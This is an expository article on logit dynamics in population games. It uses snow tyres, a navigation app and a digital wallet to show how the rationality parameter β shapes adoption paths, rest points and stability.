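# Logit dynamics of technology adoption and how the rationality parameter governs the approach to best response

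## What does it mean for a population to choose between adopting and abstaining?

The logit dynamic is a mathematical model of how the popularity of an option changes in a large population whose members choose sensibly but not perfectly. In technology adoption, the two options are adopting and abstaining. People reconsider from time to time, and each person who does so picks the better option with a probability that rises with its advantage. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply that probability rises. At β = 0, people are equally likely to choose either option. In the limit as β grows to infinity, they always choose the better option, which game theorists call the best response. At a large but finite β, behaviour resembles best response less closely than one might expect.

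### A large crowd with two options

The population is so large that no single person's choice noticeably changes the total. The adoption share, x, is the fraction of people who use the technology, so x = 0.3 means that 30% use it. Each person's payoff (in minutes, money or any other measure of benefit) depends only on x and on whether they adopt or abstain. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls this kind of situation a population game, and his opening example is commuters choosing routes to work.

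The payoff gain, g(x), is what a person gets from adopting minus what they get from abstaining when the share is x, so adopting is better when g(x) is positive and abstaining is better when it is negative. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, plotted one payoff curve for each choice against the number of people who choose one of them, and g(x) is the vertical gap between two such curves. He assumed that everyone faces the same pair of curves, as does the model here. He also noted that people often respond to the consequences of others' choices and not to the numbers as such. So a person need not know x, as long as they can tell how well each option would serve them today.

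People don't reconsider every choice continuously, so Sandholm gives each person a random alarm clock that rings, on average, once per unit of time, independently of everyone else's. If a typical person reconsiders once a month, the unit is a month. Because the rings are irregular, about 37% of people have not yet reconsidered after one unit, and about 5% after three. Between rings, a person keeps doing what they were doing. When the clock rings, they compare the two payoffs at the current share, without forecasting how it will change.

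Sandholm calls these two assumptions inertia and myopia, and he defends them together by arguing that if other people change slowly, the present is a decent guide to the near future. This defence is weakest when people can see a change coming, such as when a company has announced that it will shut down a service.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A person's best response is the option with the higher payoff given what everyone else is doing now. It is to adopt if g(x) > 0 and to abstain if g(x) < 0. If g(x) = 0, both options have the same payoff, so either is a best response.

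A Nash equilibrium is a share at which nobody gains by switching. It can take one of three forms:

- x = 0, provided that g(0) ≤ 0, so that no abstainer wants to start;
- x = 1, provided that g(1) ≥ 0, so that no adopter wants to stop;
- a share strictly between 0 and 1 at which g(x) = 0.

An in-between share can be an equilibrium only if the gain from adopting is zero, because both adopters and abstainers exist there and any nonzero gain would give one group a reason to switch. An equilibrium is strict if everyone would lose by switching. Only the end points can be strict, since people are indifferent at an in-between equilibrium.

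John Nash, who introduced this equilibrium concept in 1950, interpreted it in two ways. In the familiar interpretation, fully rational players who know the whole game reason their way to the equilibrium. The other appeared only in his unpublished thesis and was little known for decades. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes it at length. In it, Nash imagined large populations who play repeatedly, need not understand the game, and merely "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their options. He called this the mass-action interpretation. It suits technology adoption far better than the first, but unlike the first, it requires showing that people who adjust in this way reach an equilibrium, and whether they do depends on the shape of g.

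### Three cases

| Case | Payoff gain | Nash equilibria | Everyday technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain | g = 1 | x = 1 (strict) | Snow tyres |
| Crowding | g = 0.8 − x | x = 0.8 | Navigation app |
| Network benefits | g = x − 0.4 | x = 0 and x = 1 (both strict), x = 0.4 | Digital wallet |

Snow tyres grip the road about equally well whether or not the neighbours have them. The gain from adopting them, g, is therefore the same at every share x of adopters, and setting it to 1 only fixes the unit of measurement. Because g is positive, an abstainer always prefers to switch, so the only equilibrium is x = 1, where everyone adopts.

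With crowding, adopters reduce each other's benefit. If a navigation app sends too many users around a jam, the detour jams too. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) works through an example with two roads, one of which sometimes has an accident. Informed drivers have an advantage over uninformed ones only while their share of all drivers is below a threshold, which is 4/15, or about 27%, with the paper's illustrative numbers. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) simulated a freeway and the smaller roads beside it, and found that travel times on the different routes evened out at about 17% app usage.

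In the model of Wu and colleagues, the gain from adopting falls to zero and stays there, because the service is free and never leaves its users worse off than drivers without it. If using the service takes a little money or attention, the gain turns negative once enough people have signed up. The line g = 0.8 − x has this shape, with 0.8 chosen for illustration rather than estimated. The gain is 0.8 at x = 0, so people want to adopt, and −0.2 at x = 1, so they want to abstain. The only point where nobody has a reason to switch is x = 0.8, where the gain is zero.

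That doesn't make 0.8 a good outcome. If abstaining always has a payoff of zero, the total benefit to adopters is x(0.8 − x), which peaks at x = 0.4 and falls to zero at x = 0.8. Schelling made a similar point about the traffic helicopter, whose reports may divert just enough drivers to make both routes equally unattractive. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) shows that apps can even raise the average travel time in a model where their users choose between two routes by a logit rule.

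With network benefits, by contrast, each adopter makes the technology more useful to the rest. A digital wallet is of little use if hardly anyone sends or accepts digital payments. Crouzet and colleagues (2023) studied India's demonetisation, which made cash scarce for a time, and found that wallet use rose and stayed higher afterwards. *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (2026) cites their estimate that 45% of the response came from users making the wallet more useful to one another.

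In the case g = x − 0.4, the benefit of adopting equals the share of other users and the running cost is 0.4. If nobody adopts, a lone adopter would bear the cost and get no benefit, so x = 0 is an equilibrium. If everybody adopts, each person is 0.6 better off than if they left, so x = 1 is also an equilibrium. At x = 0.4, the benefit equals the cost. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, find the same pattern among financial institutions deciding whether to use a government's bonds as a common benchmark. Zero adoption is always an equilibrium, and if the bonds are good enough, a smaller and a larger positive network are equilibria as well. Their larger network leaves out some institutions because costs differ among them, whereas with a single cost for everyone, as in g = x − 0.4, it includes the whole population.

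### The best-response dynamic

An equilibrium is a resting place, and the definition is silent on how a population gets there. The alarm clocks supply the missing motion. Write B(x) for the fraction of people who choose adoption when their clocks ring at share x. Per unit of time, abstainers become adopters at rate (1 − x)B(x), and adopters become abstainers at rate x(1 − B(x)). Subtracting the outflow from the inflow gives

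dx/dt = (1 − x)B(x) − x(1 − B(x)) = B(x) − x.

The share of adopters, x, moves towards the fraction of the population that would choose to adopt now, at a speed equal to the gap between the two. Individuals revise their choices at random times, but in a very large population this randomness averages out over any fixed stretch of time, so the path of x is deterministic.

If everyone who reconsiders takes the best response, the equation becomes the best-response dynamic. When adopting is better (g > 0), B = 1 and dx/dt = 1 − x. When abstaining is better (g < 0), B = 0 and dx/dt = −x. When the two are equally good (g = 0), B can take any value from 0 to 1.

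With snow tyres, the share of adopters in a population that starts with none is x = 1 − e^(−t). The share is 90% after 2.3 units of time and approaches 100% but never reaches it. Everyone prefers adopting from the start, so the whole delay comes from people waiting for a chance to revise their choice.

Adoption of the navigation app follows the same curve at first because the gain g is positive. The share of users reaches x = 0.8 at t = 1.61 and stays there, since any further rise would make the gain negative and lead people to drop the app, and any fall would lead people to adopt it again. If everyone starts as a user, the share falls to 0.8 by t = 0.22. Individuals can keep switching after the share settles, as long as the number dropping the app equals the number adopting it.

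The long-run use of the digital wallet depends on the share of people who use it at the start. If that share is x = 0.39, the gain from adopting is slightly negative, so people leave as they get chances to revise their choice, and only 5% still use the wallet after two units of time. The gain is slightly positive at x = 0.41, and 92% use the wallet after the same time. The equilibrium at 0.4 therefore separates the two outcomes, and populations that start near it move away from it. Dong and Wu call their counterpart of this equilibrium the critical mass.

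### Adoption that people can undo

The model includes the outflow term x(1 − B(x)) because people who have adopted can still choose to abstain. Many well-known models of technology diffusion omit this term, including the best known, the Bass model of 1969, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its many descendants. In the original, the share of people who have bought, F, follows dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF), where p measures spontaneous purchases and q measures imitation. Each person buys once and then leaves the process, so F can only rise. This is reasonable for a durable good. *Agent-based and macroscopic modeling of the complex socio-economic systems* (2013) derives the Bass equation from a model of two-way herding by preventing consumers from becoming potential consumers again.

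*Pricing Problems in Adoption of New Technologies* (2025) models a population in which non-adopters choose by a logit rule in each period and adopters never reconsider. If F is the current share of adopters and P is the probability that a non-adopter adopts, the share in the next period is F + (1 − F)P. Since a logit probability is never zero, adoption keeps rising towards 100% even if abstaining has the higher payoff.

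Irreversibility also changes the outcome under exact best response. If 90% of drivers have the navigation app and cannot give it up, the share stays at 90%, although each of them would gain by quitting. A wallet used by 39% of the population would likewise stay at 39% instead of falling to zero.

The share of adopters can fall even when each person chooses only once. *Balancing Morality and Economics* (Vyas, Devaraj and Kavitha, 2026) studies purchases that people rarely reverse, such as electric cars and solar panels. In its model, consumers decide one after another, once each, and the share is the fraction of adopters among those who have decided so far. If everyone chooses by best response, the expected change after k decisions is (B(x) − x)/(k + 1). The share moves in the same direction as in the best-response dynamic, because newcomers who abstain lower it even though nobody quits. But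 each decision moves the share less than the one before, so early choices have an increasingly strong influence on what follows.

The reversible model fits technologies that people keep paying for or keep choosing to use, such as apps, subscriptions and payment methods. Dong and Wu make the cost in their model recurring because an institution has to maintain the staff and systems that let it use the reference, and can stop doing so.

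### The jump at zero gain

Under exact best response, B jumps from 0 to 1 at the share where g = 0, however little is at stake there. In the wallet case, nobody who reconsiders adopts at x = 0.399, where the gain is −0.001, but everybody who reconsiders adopts at x = 0.401, where it is +0.001. This is hard to believe as a description of people, since it requires them to detect the sign of a tiny difference without error. Sandholm makes this objection to discontinuous rules in general, because they require exact information about current conditions.

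Because of the leap, the standard theorem that guarantees a single path from each starting point doesn't always apply, since it requires the speed dx/dt to vary without jumps. If the wallet's share starts at exactly x = 0.4, it may stay there for ever, head for 0 or 1 immediately, or wait for any length of time and then head for either. In the crowding case the path is unique, but it comes to rest at 0.8 only if exactly 80% of the people who reconsider choose to adopt. They are all indifferent at that point, so their own payoffs don't explain why 80% would adopt.

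If people differed, total adoption would change smoothly, even if each individual still switched abruptly. Dong and Wu's institutions have a smooth spread of costs, so a small rise in the share of adopters leads only a few more to adopt. The logit rule instead smooths each individual's choice. A person who reconsiders adopts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), so at moderate β a gain g of 0.001 raises the probability only slightly above one half.

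## Where does the logit rule come from, and what does its parameter measure?

Many smooth curves rise from 0 to 1 as the gain from adopting, g, grows, and any of them would remove the jump at g = 0. The logit curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), stands out because it follows from two different accounts of how a person decides. In the first, random shocks disturb the payoffs and the person picks the option with the larger total. In the second, the person chooses the probability of adopting directly, with a penalty for probabilities near 0 or 1. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001) set out both in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*.

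### Random shocks to the payoffs

The payoff is u₁ from adopting and u₀ from abstaining, so g = u₁ − u₀. When a person's clock rings, they compare u₁ + ε₁ with u₀ + ε₀, where ε₁ and ε₀ are independent random shocks. They adopt if u₁ + ε₁ is larger, that is, if ε₀ < g + ε₁.

The logit rule follows if both shocks have a Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists use for quantities such as a river's highest level in a year. The probability that such a shock falls below z is F(z) = exp(−exp(−βz)), so a larger β means less spread. (This version has a mean slightly above zero. Subtracting the mean from both shocks leaves the comparison unchanged.)

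Take one possible value z of ε₁. The person then adopts if ε₀ falls below g + z, which has probability F(g + z). Averaging over all values of z, with f for the density of the shock, gives

p = ∫ f(z) F(g + z) dz.

The substitution s = exp(−βz) turns f(z) dz into exp(−s) ds, and F(g + z) into exp(−s·exp(−βg)). With s running from 0 to infinity,

p = ∫ exp(−s(1 + exp(−βg))) ds = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)).

Only the difference between the shocks, D = ε₀ − ε₁, affects the choice, since the person adopts whenever D < g. The formula for p therefore gives the probability that D lies below g, which means D has a logistic distribution. Each Gumbel shock has variance π²/(6β²). Because the shocks are independent, their variances add, so D has variance π²/(3β²) and a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. At β = 2, the standard deviation is about 0.9, and the shocks stop the person from adopting in 27% of choices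 when the gain is 0.5, but in only 2% when the gain is 2.

Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming Gumbel shocks. This is a problem with three or more options, because independent shocks from a common distribution must then be Gumbel to produce the logit rule. It matters less with two options, because the shocks can have any distribution as long as their difference is logistic. Normal shocks produce a slightly different curve, the probit.

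### A price on certainty

Now drop the shocks and let the person choose p itself. Their expected payoff is u₀ + pg, which is highest at p = 1 whenever g is positive. To get anything other than best response, the person must also care about p for its own sake. Suppose that they value the entropy of their choice,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

at 1/β per unit. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero if the person is certain to adopt or certain to abstain, and it peaks at ln 2, or about 0.693, for a coin toss. The person maximises pg + (1/β)H(p), leaving out u₀ because it doesn't depend on p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

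g − (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0,

so ln(p/(1 − p)) = βg, and solving for p gives the logit rule again. The second derivative, −1/(βp(1 − p)), is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. And because entropy rises infinitely steeply at p = 0 and falls infinitely steeply at p = 1, the person never settles on either end at a finite β.

With β = 1 and g = 1, for example, adopting for certain is worth 1, and deciding by a fair coin toss is worth 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193. The person does best by adopting with probability 0.731, which is worth 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313.

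### Why both accounts give the same rule

The agreement extends beyond the Gumbel distribution. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) proved that for almost any random shocks, there is a deterministic penalty V such that a person who maximises expected payoff minus V chooses with exactly the same probabilities as a person facing the shocks. The shocks may be correlated and may differ between options, provided that every combination of values is possible and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs.

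With two options, the penalty can be derived from G, the distribution function of D. The person with shocks adopts with probability G(g), while a person with a penalty V(p) chooses p so that V′(p) = g. They adopt with the same probability if V′(p) = G⁻¹(p), the gain at which the shocks would produce the probability p. For logistic D, that gain is (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)), and integrating it gives −(1/β)H(p), the entropy term with its sign reversed.

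For more options, Hofbauer and Sandholm use a symmetry in the choice probabilities. If a small rise in the payoff of option j lowers the probability of option i, the same rise in the payoff of i lowers the probability of j by the same amount. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of a single function, from which Hofbauer and Sandholm obtain V by a standard transformation.

The converse can fail. They show that with four or more options, no random shocks reproduce the choices of a person whose penalty is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. The converse does hold for a choice between adopting and abstaining. A person with this logarithmic penalty adopts with probability 0.618 when the gain is 1, and suitable random shocks would reproduce this person's adoption probability at every gain.

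In the account with shocks, the entropy term is the average shock of the option a person picks, provided the shocks are Gumbel and average zero. This average is positive because a person who picks the larger total tends to pick an option with a favourable shock, and it equals exactly (1/β)H(p). In the example with β = 1 and g = 1, the person gets on average 0.731 from the gain and 0.582 from favourable shocks. Whether that 0.582 is a real benefit depends on what the shocks are.

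### Odds, and the units of β

The first-order condition implies that the logarithm of the odds of adopting, p/(1 − p), equals βg. Each extra unit of gain therefore multiplies the odds by exp(β), whatever the initial gain. At g = 0 the odds are even, and near that point p is roughly 1/2 + βg/4. With β = 10, a gain of 0.001 gives a p of about 0.5025. For p to reach 0.9 with the same gain, β would have to be about 2,200.

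| β | Adoption probability at g = 1 | Odds at g = 1 | Adoption probability at g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.731 |

The adoption probability depends only on the product βg. A person with β = 10 almost always makes the better choice when the gain is 1, but when the gain is 0.1, they choose no better than a person with β = 1 does when the gain is 1. The meaning of β therefore depends on the units of the payoff. If a navigation app saves 10 minutes and β is 0.2 per minute, then βg = 2 and the adoption probability is 0.881. In hours, the gain is 1/6 and β is 12 per hour, so the probability is the same. We can't call β = 5 high or low without knowing what one unit of payoff represents, and two estimates of β are comparable only if the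 payoffs are.

For the same reason, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) uses this in a policy proposal for a population stuck with a wasteful technology: taxing the payoffs from all technologies at the same rate works like lowering β. An 80% tax would turn a β of 10 into an effective β of 2. At a pre-tax gain of 1, the probability of choosing the better option would fall from 0.99995 to 0.881. But adding the same amount to both payoffs does not change the choice probabilities, because g stays the same.

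The arithmetic holds only if the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. If people misjudge payoffs by a fixed percentage, doubling the payoffs also doubles their errors, and they choose no better than before, which in the formula means that β has halved. So whether higher stakes make people choose more accurately depends on where the noise comes from.

### Errors and experiments

The noise may be error. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, mention errors in estimating the payoffs and in carrying out the best response. For example, someone may overestimate the fees of a digital wallet, or intend to install it and forget. In that case, "rationality parameter" is a reasonable name for β, because a person with a higher β gets closer to what they would want if they saw the payoffs correctly and acted on them.

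Random errors need not follow the logit rule, since a person could choose wrongly 5% of the time whatever the stakes. Under the logit rule, errors are rarer when they would lose the person more, which seems right for most decisions about technology. The entropy term fits this account if we treat it as the effort of being careful. The person could get p closer to 1, but only by checking the fees again or setting a reminder, and 1/β measures how heavily that effort counts against the payoff.

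The noise could also be deliberate. Leonardos and colleagues describe people who balance exploiting what has worked with exploring alternatives. They call the weight on entropy the temperature, T, which corresponds to 1/β. The higher the temperature, the more people hedge and try alternatives instead of concentrating on the option with the better record. Trying a wallet that currently looks worse can be sensible if there is something to learn from it, so a low β needn't indicate poor judgement.

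The logit rule is a crude model of exploration, though. The entropy term depends only on how evenly a person spreads their choices, not on how much they still have to learn. With the same β and gain, a person who has used the wallet for ten years experiments as often as one who has never seen it. A modeller who wants to represent exploration realistically would probably make β rise with experience.

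### Differences in taste

In a third account, choices vary because people differ in ways that the payoff function leaves out, not because anyone errs or experiments. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits the basic model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 imagined an individual drawing a new set of utilities at random each time they chose. McFadden observed that this is formally equivalent to drawing a new individual each time from a population whose members have different but fixed utilities. The choice frequencies are the same, but each member of the population always takes the option that is best for them, as traditional economic theory requires.

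In a retrospective for ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described a tipping point in the distribution of tastes that moves when cost changes, so that everyone whose taste lies between the old and new points switches. For adoption, a person's taste is their value of D, and they adopt if the common gain g exceeds it. A low β then means that tastes vary widely compared with g. Everyone may still be choosing optimally, so a low β here reflects the modeller's lack of information about tastes, not a lack of rationality.

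The distinction has practical consequences. Take the snow tyres, whose gain is 1 at every adoption share, and let β = 2, so that 88.1% of the people who reconsider choose to adopt. Now suppose that a government makes the tyres compulsory. If the other 11.9% were making a mistake, the average benefit of the tyres rises from 0.881 to 1. If they had reasons of their own, such as a car that stays in the garage all winter, the law hurts them. With free choice, the average benefit including these personal reasons is (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βg)), or 1.063, and compulsion lowers it to 1. The same adoption figures would support the law under one interpretation and count against it under the other. (This leaves aside any effect of one driver's tyres on other people's safety.)

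We also can't tell from the path of the adoption share whether people's tastes are fixed for life or redrawn each time they reconsider. If tastes are fixed and everyone reconsiders at the same average rate, the people reconsidering at any moment are a random sample of the population, and a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−βg(x))) of them prefer to adopt. This fraction is the same when tastes are redrawn, so the share x follows the same equation in both cases. Hofbauer and Sandholm's working paper uses this equation for both kinds of model.

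If tastes are fixed, nobody switches once the share of snow-tyre users has settled at 88.1%. If everyone draws new shocks at each decision, the share stays the same but the adopters change: about 10% of the population gives up the tyres per unit of time and another 10% takes them up. Following the same people over several decisions would reveal this turnover, but it would not fully separate tastes from mistakes. A person who always misjudges the tyres in the same way behaves just like a person who dislikes them, and tastes that change from month to month look like mistakes.

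### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay start from a person who doesn't know the payoffs and has to pay to find out. The person may investigate whatever they like, in as much detail as they like, and then takes the option that looks best. The cost of investigating is proportional to the expected fall in the person's uncertainty, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. One way to picture this is a fixed fee for each yes-or-no question. If λ is the cost per unit of information, the best strategy for two options leads to log-odds of

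ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + g/λ,

where p₀ is the probability of adopting before the person has learned anything about the present case. If the two options look alike in advance, p₀ is one half, the first term vanishes, and what remains is the logit rule with β = 1/λ. To learn for certain which of two equally promising options is better then costs ln 2/β, which is about 0.35 at β = 2.

On this account, β measures how easily a person can get information. It depends on the person's surroundings as much as on the person, so a good comparison website could raise it. The account also gives a reason why higher stakes should improve choices. If all payoffs double while λ stays the same, learning about them becomes more worthwhile, and Matějka and McKay show that the person behaves as though λ had halved.

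The condition that the options look alike in advance is hard to justify for technology adoption, where people usually know a lot about abstaining and little about the new product. Suppose wariness of it lowers p₀ to 0.2. With β = 2 and a gain of 1, the adoption probability is then 0.649 instead of 0.881, as if the gain were 0.69 smaller. One could add a constant to g to account for this, but its value would have to change as the technology became familiar, because p₀ depends on the cost of information and on what people expect. People must also be uncertain about the payoffs, because someone who already knows both needs no information and takes the better option, however large λ is.

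### From psychology to game theory

The logit rule reached game theory through psychology and the study of travel. Statisticians were fitting the two-option curve to data in the 1940s. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a rule for any number of options from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. The axiom implies that each option has a weight and that people choose it in proportion to that weight, but it does not specify how weights depend on payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that if the weight increases with the payoff, and the rule can also be derived from random shocks or a deterministic penalty, the weight must be an exponential function of the payoff, as in logit. With shocks, only payoff differences affect choices, and only exponential weights have a ratio that depends on the difference alone.

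The economist Gerard Debreu soon objected to Luce's axiom, and McFadden illustrates the objection with a pony and two bicycles. Suppose people are evenly split between the pony and one bicycle. A second bicycle in another colour should take buyers mainly from the first, leaving the pony with half. The logit rule instead gives each of the three options a third. A model with only two options avoids the problem, but the modeller has to decide what counts as one option. Treating two nearly identical wallets as separate choices rather than one would raise predicted total adoption from a half to two thirds.

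McFadden built on Luce and on the economist Jacob Marschak, who had brought this work into economics. McFadden recalls that he was prompted by Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student analysing decisions about highway routes, and that in 1965 he wrote a computer program to estimate the model. He came to interpret the randomness as differences between people, whereas Thurstone had interpreted it as variation within one person's mind.

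In game theory, Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, describes a rule from his work of the previous year in which the log-odds of one strategy over another are proportional to the difference in payoffs. He gives players random alarm clocks like Sandholm's and attributes the noise to bounded rationality, people's limited capacity to work out what is best. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, came to exponential weights through the theory of learning. They modified fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of opponents' past actions, by making the probability of each action an exponential function of its payoff against that average. They showed that such a player does nearly as well as the best response to the average would have done, whatever the opponents do. By 2001, Hofbauer and Sandholm had written the logit dynamic as a differential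 equation for a whole population. For a choice between adopting and abstaining, it is dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−βg(x))) − x.

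## How does the adoption share move over time?

In the logit dynamic, as in the best-response dynamic, the adoption share x changes at a rate equal to the inflow of new adopters minus the outflow of people who quit. The only difference is that a person who reconsiders adopts with the logit probability p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−βg(x))), so dx/dt = p(x) − x. In *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) carry out the same derivation for any number of options and almost any random shocks to the payoffs.

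This equation describes a smooth path, but in a population of N people the actual change also has a random part. About N clocks ring per unit of time, and each ring changes the share by at most 1/N, which adds a variance of at most 1/N². Together, N rings add a variance of at most 1/N, or a standard deviation of at most 1/√N. Over one unit of time, that is at most one percentage point in a town of 10,000 people and a tenth of a point in a city of a million. More generally, over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the actual share stays within a chosen margin of the smooth path approaches 1 as the population grows. Sandholm gives this result, which Kurtz proved in 1970. It doesn't extend to unlimited time, because a finite population that keeps choosing by a logit rule eventually visits every possible share.

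### When the gain is fixed

If the gain is the same at every share, as with snow tyres, then p is a constant and the solution is

x(t) = p + (x(0) − p)e^(−t).

We can get the same expression without solving the equation. By time t, a fraction e^(−t) of the population has not yet reconsidered, and a share x(0) of those people are adopters. Everyone else has reconsidered at least once, and a fraction p of them chose adoption the last time they did. Adding the adopters in the two groups gives x(0)e^(−t) + p(1 − e^(−t)).

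β appears in the solution only through p, so it moves the destination but not the speed. At any β, the share covers half the distance to p in 0.69 units of time and 90% of it in 2.3. This makes sense, because β governs what people choose when their clocks ring, and the clocks of a more rational population ring no more often.

The time to reach a given share does depend on β. Starting from no users, snow tyres reach 50% after 0.84 units of time if β = 2 and after 1.15 if β = 1. If β = 0, they approach 50% but never reach it. Someone who compared two towns by how long each took to reach 50% could easily mistake a difference in long-run share for a difference in how fast adoption approaches that share.

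### Crowding and network benefits

When the gain depends on x, the equation rarely has a convenient solution, but we can still find out how quickly the share returns to a rest point after a small disturbance. Let x* be the rest point, so that p(x*) = x*. The slope of the logit curve with respect to the gain is βp(1 − p), so the slope of p(x) − x at the rest point is βg′(x*)x*(1 − x*) − 1. A small gap between x and x* therefore shrinks like e^(−rt), with

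r = 1 − βg′(x*)x*(1 − x*).

The 1 comes from people reconsidering at the usual rate, and the other term comes from the gap's effect on their choices. If the navigation app has slightly too many users, it becomes less useful, so fewer of the people who reconsider choose it and the gap closes faster than it would with a fixed gain. Extra users make the digital wallet more attractive, so its share stays too high for longer.

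| Technology, with β = 5 | Rest point | Local rate r | Time to halve a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow tyres, g = 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Navigation app, g = 0.8 − x | 0.664 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Digital wallet, g = x − 0.4 | 0.936 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

β can affect the speed as long as the gain responds to the share. For the navigation app, the rate rises from 2.12 at β = 5 to 3.06 at β = 10, and it grows without limit as β increases. This agrees with the best-response path, which reaches its equilibrium in a finite time instead of only getting closer to it. With network benefits, the second term can exceed 1 and make r negative. Small gaps between the share and the rest point then grow, so the rest point is a critical mass.

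### Why the adoption curve need not be S-shaped

Plots of adoption against time often have an S shape, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The logit rule's S-shaped curve doesn't explain this, because it plots the probability of adopting against the gain, not against time. With snow tyres, the gain never changes, so the population stays at a single point on the logit curve. The adoption curve is steepest at the start and flattens from then on.

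For a rising share to speed up, the slope of p(x) − x must be positive, which requires

βg′(x)p(x)(1 − p(x)) > 1.

Because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, adoption can speed up only if βg′(x), people's sensitivity times the benefit of one more user, exceeds 4 somewhere. For the wallet, g′ = 1, so adoption slows down the whole way when β is 4 or less.

At β = 5 the wallet just passes this test, and its path from zero has an unusual shape:

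| Share of wallet users | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

At the start, adopting loses 0.4, but 12% of the people who reconsider adopt anyway, and there are no users yet who could quit. The share therefore grows at 0.119 per unit of time. As users accumulate, some start to leave, and growth slows to 0.069 at a share of 21%, when 28% of the people who reconsider choose the wallet. After that, network benefits speed growth up again. It peaks at 0.131 when the share is 59%, then fades as the share approaches 94%.

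The wallet's share keeps rising, but growth slows enough in the first two units of time that an observer would probably think it was levelling off at a low share. At a somewhat higher β it would level off, because the speed falls to zero on the way and the share stops there. Under exact best response, nobody would have adopted the wallet.

An S shape can also have causes outside the choice rule. If the price of a product falls steadily, so that the gain rises from well below zero to well above it, the share follows the logit curve with a lag of about one unit of time. Imitation can produce an S shape even with a fixed gain, because people have few adopters to copy at first. So an S-shaped curve in the data is poor evidence for a logit rule, and its steepness is not an estimate of β.

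### A quantity that rises along every path

With two options, the share can't cycle in continuous time. Its rate of change, dx/dt, depends only on x, so it always moves in the same direction from any given share. A cycle would have to pass through some share both rising and falling. The share must therefore keep rising or keep falling towards a rest point, unless it starts at a rest point. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) shows that if the gain falls linearly as the share rises, there is only one rest point at every β. The navigation app therefore ends up at the same share wherever it starts.

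A more general argument also works for many games with more than two options. It uses the potential, U(x), which for two options is the area under the gain curve from 0 to x. If a few people switch to adopting, the potential changes by the gain of each person who switches. Under the logit dynamic, the potential itself can fall, because some people choose the worse option. But the potential plus an entropy term,

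Π(x) = U(x) + H(x)/β,

never falls. Its slope is g(x) − (1/β) ln(x/(1 − x)). This is positive exactly when βg(x) is larger than the log-odds of x, which is exactly when p(x) is larger than x and the share is rising. When the slope is negative, the share is falling. Either way, the population moves in the direction that increases Π, and it stops only where the slope is zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

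The wallet at β = 5 shows the effect of the entropy term. As the share rises from 0 to 40%, the potential falls from 0 to −0.08, because each new user loses by switching. But Π, which includes the entropy term, rises from 0 to 0.055 over the same range and reaches 0.111 at the rest point. The entropy gained as the population becomes mixed outweighs the lost payoff. At a higher β, entropy would count for less and might not be enough to move the population past 40%.

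The result doesn't depend on the logit formula. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the corresponding result for other random shocks by replacing the entropy term with the penalty that represents those shocks.

Π can rise while people become worse off. For the navigation app, the potential is 0.8x − x²/2, which increases until x = 0.8, but the total benefit to users peaks at x = 0.4. With β = 10, a population that starts with no users passes this peak and goes on to 71% adoption, where the total benefit is 0.064 instead of 0.16. Each person who switches considers their own gain, which the potential adds up, and ignores the delay they cause to everyone else.

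### Revising in batches

The argument against cycles assumes that people reconsider one at a time, so that each of them sees the effect of the previous choices. But companies may renew their software contracts every January, and a navigation service may send new travel times to all its users at once. Suppose that in every period a random fraction δ of the population reconsiders together, and that all of them respond to the share at the start of the period. The next share is then

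x + δ(p(x) − x).

Near the rest point, each period multiplies the gap by 1 − δr, where r is the local rate. If δr is between 1 and 2, the share overshoots the rest point but lands closer to it each time. If δr is greater than 2, the share lands further away each time, so the rest point is unstable.

For the navigation app with β = 10, the rest point is 0.710 and r is 3.06, so the rest point becomes unstable once more than about 65% of people revise in the same period. With 80% revising, the share eventually alternates between 44% and 87%. With 100%, it alternates between 12% and 99.9%. Nearly everyone opens the app because the roads it recommends were clear last time, finds them jammed, and stops using it for a period.

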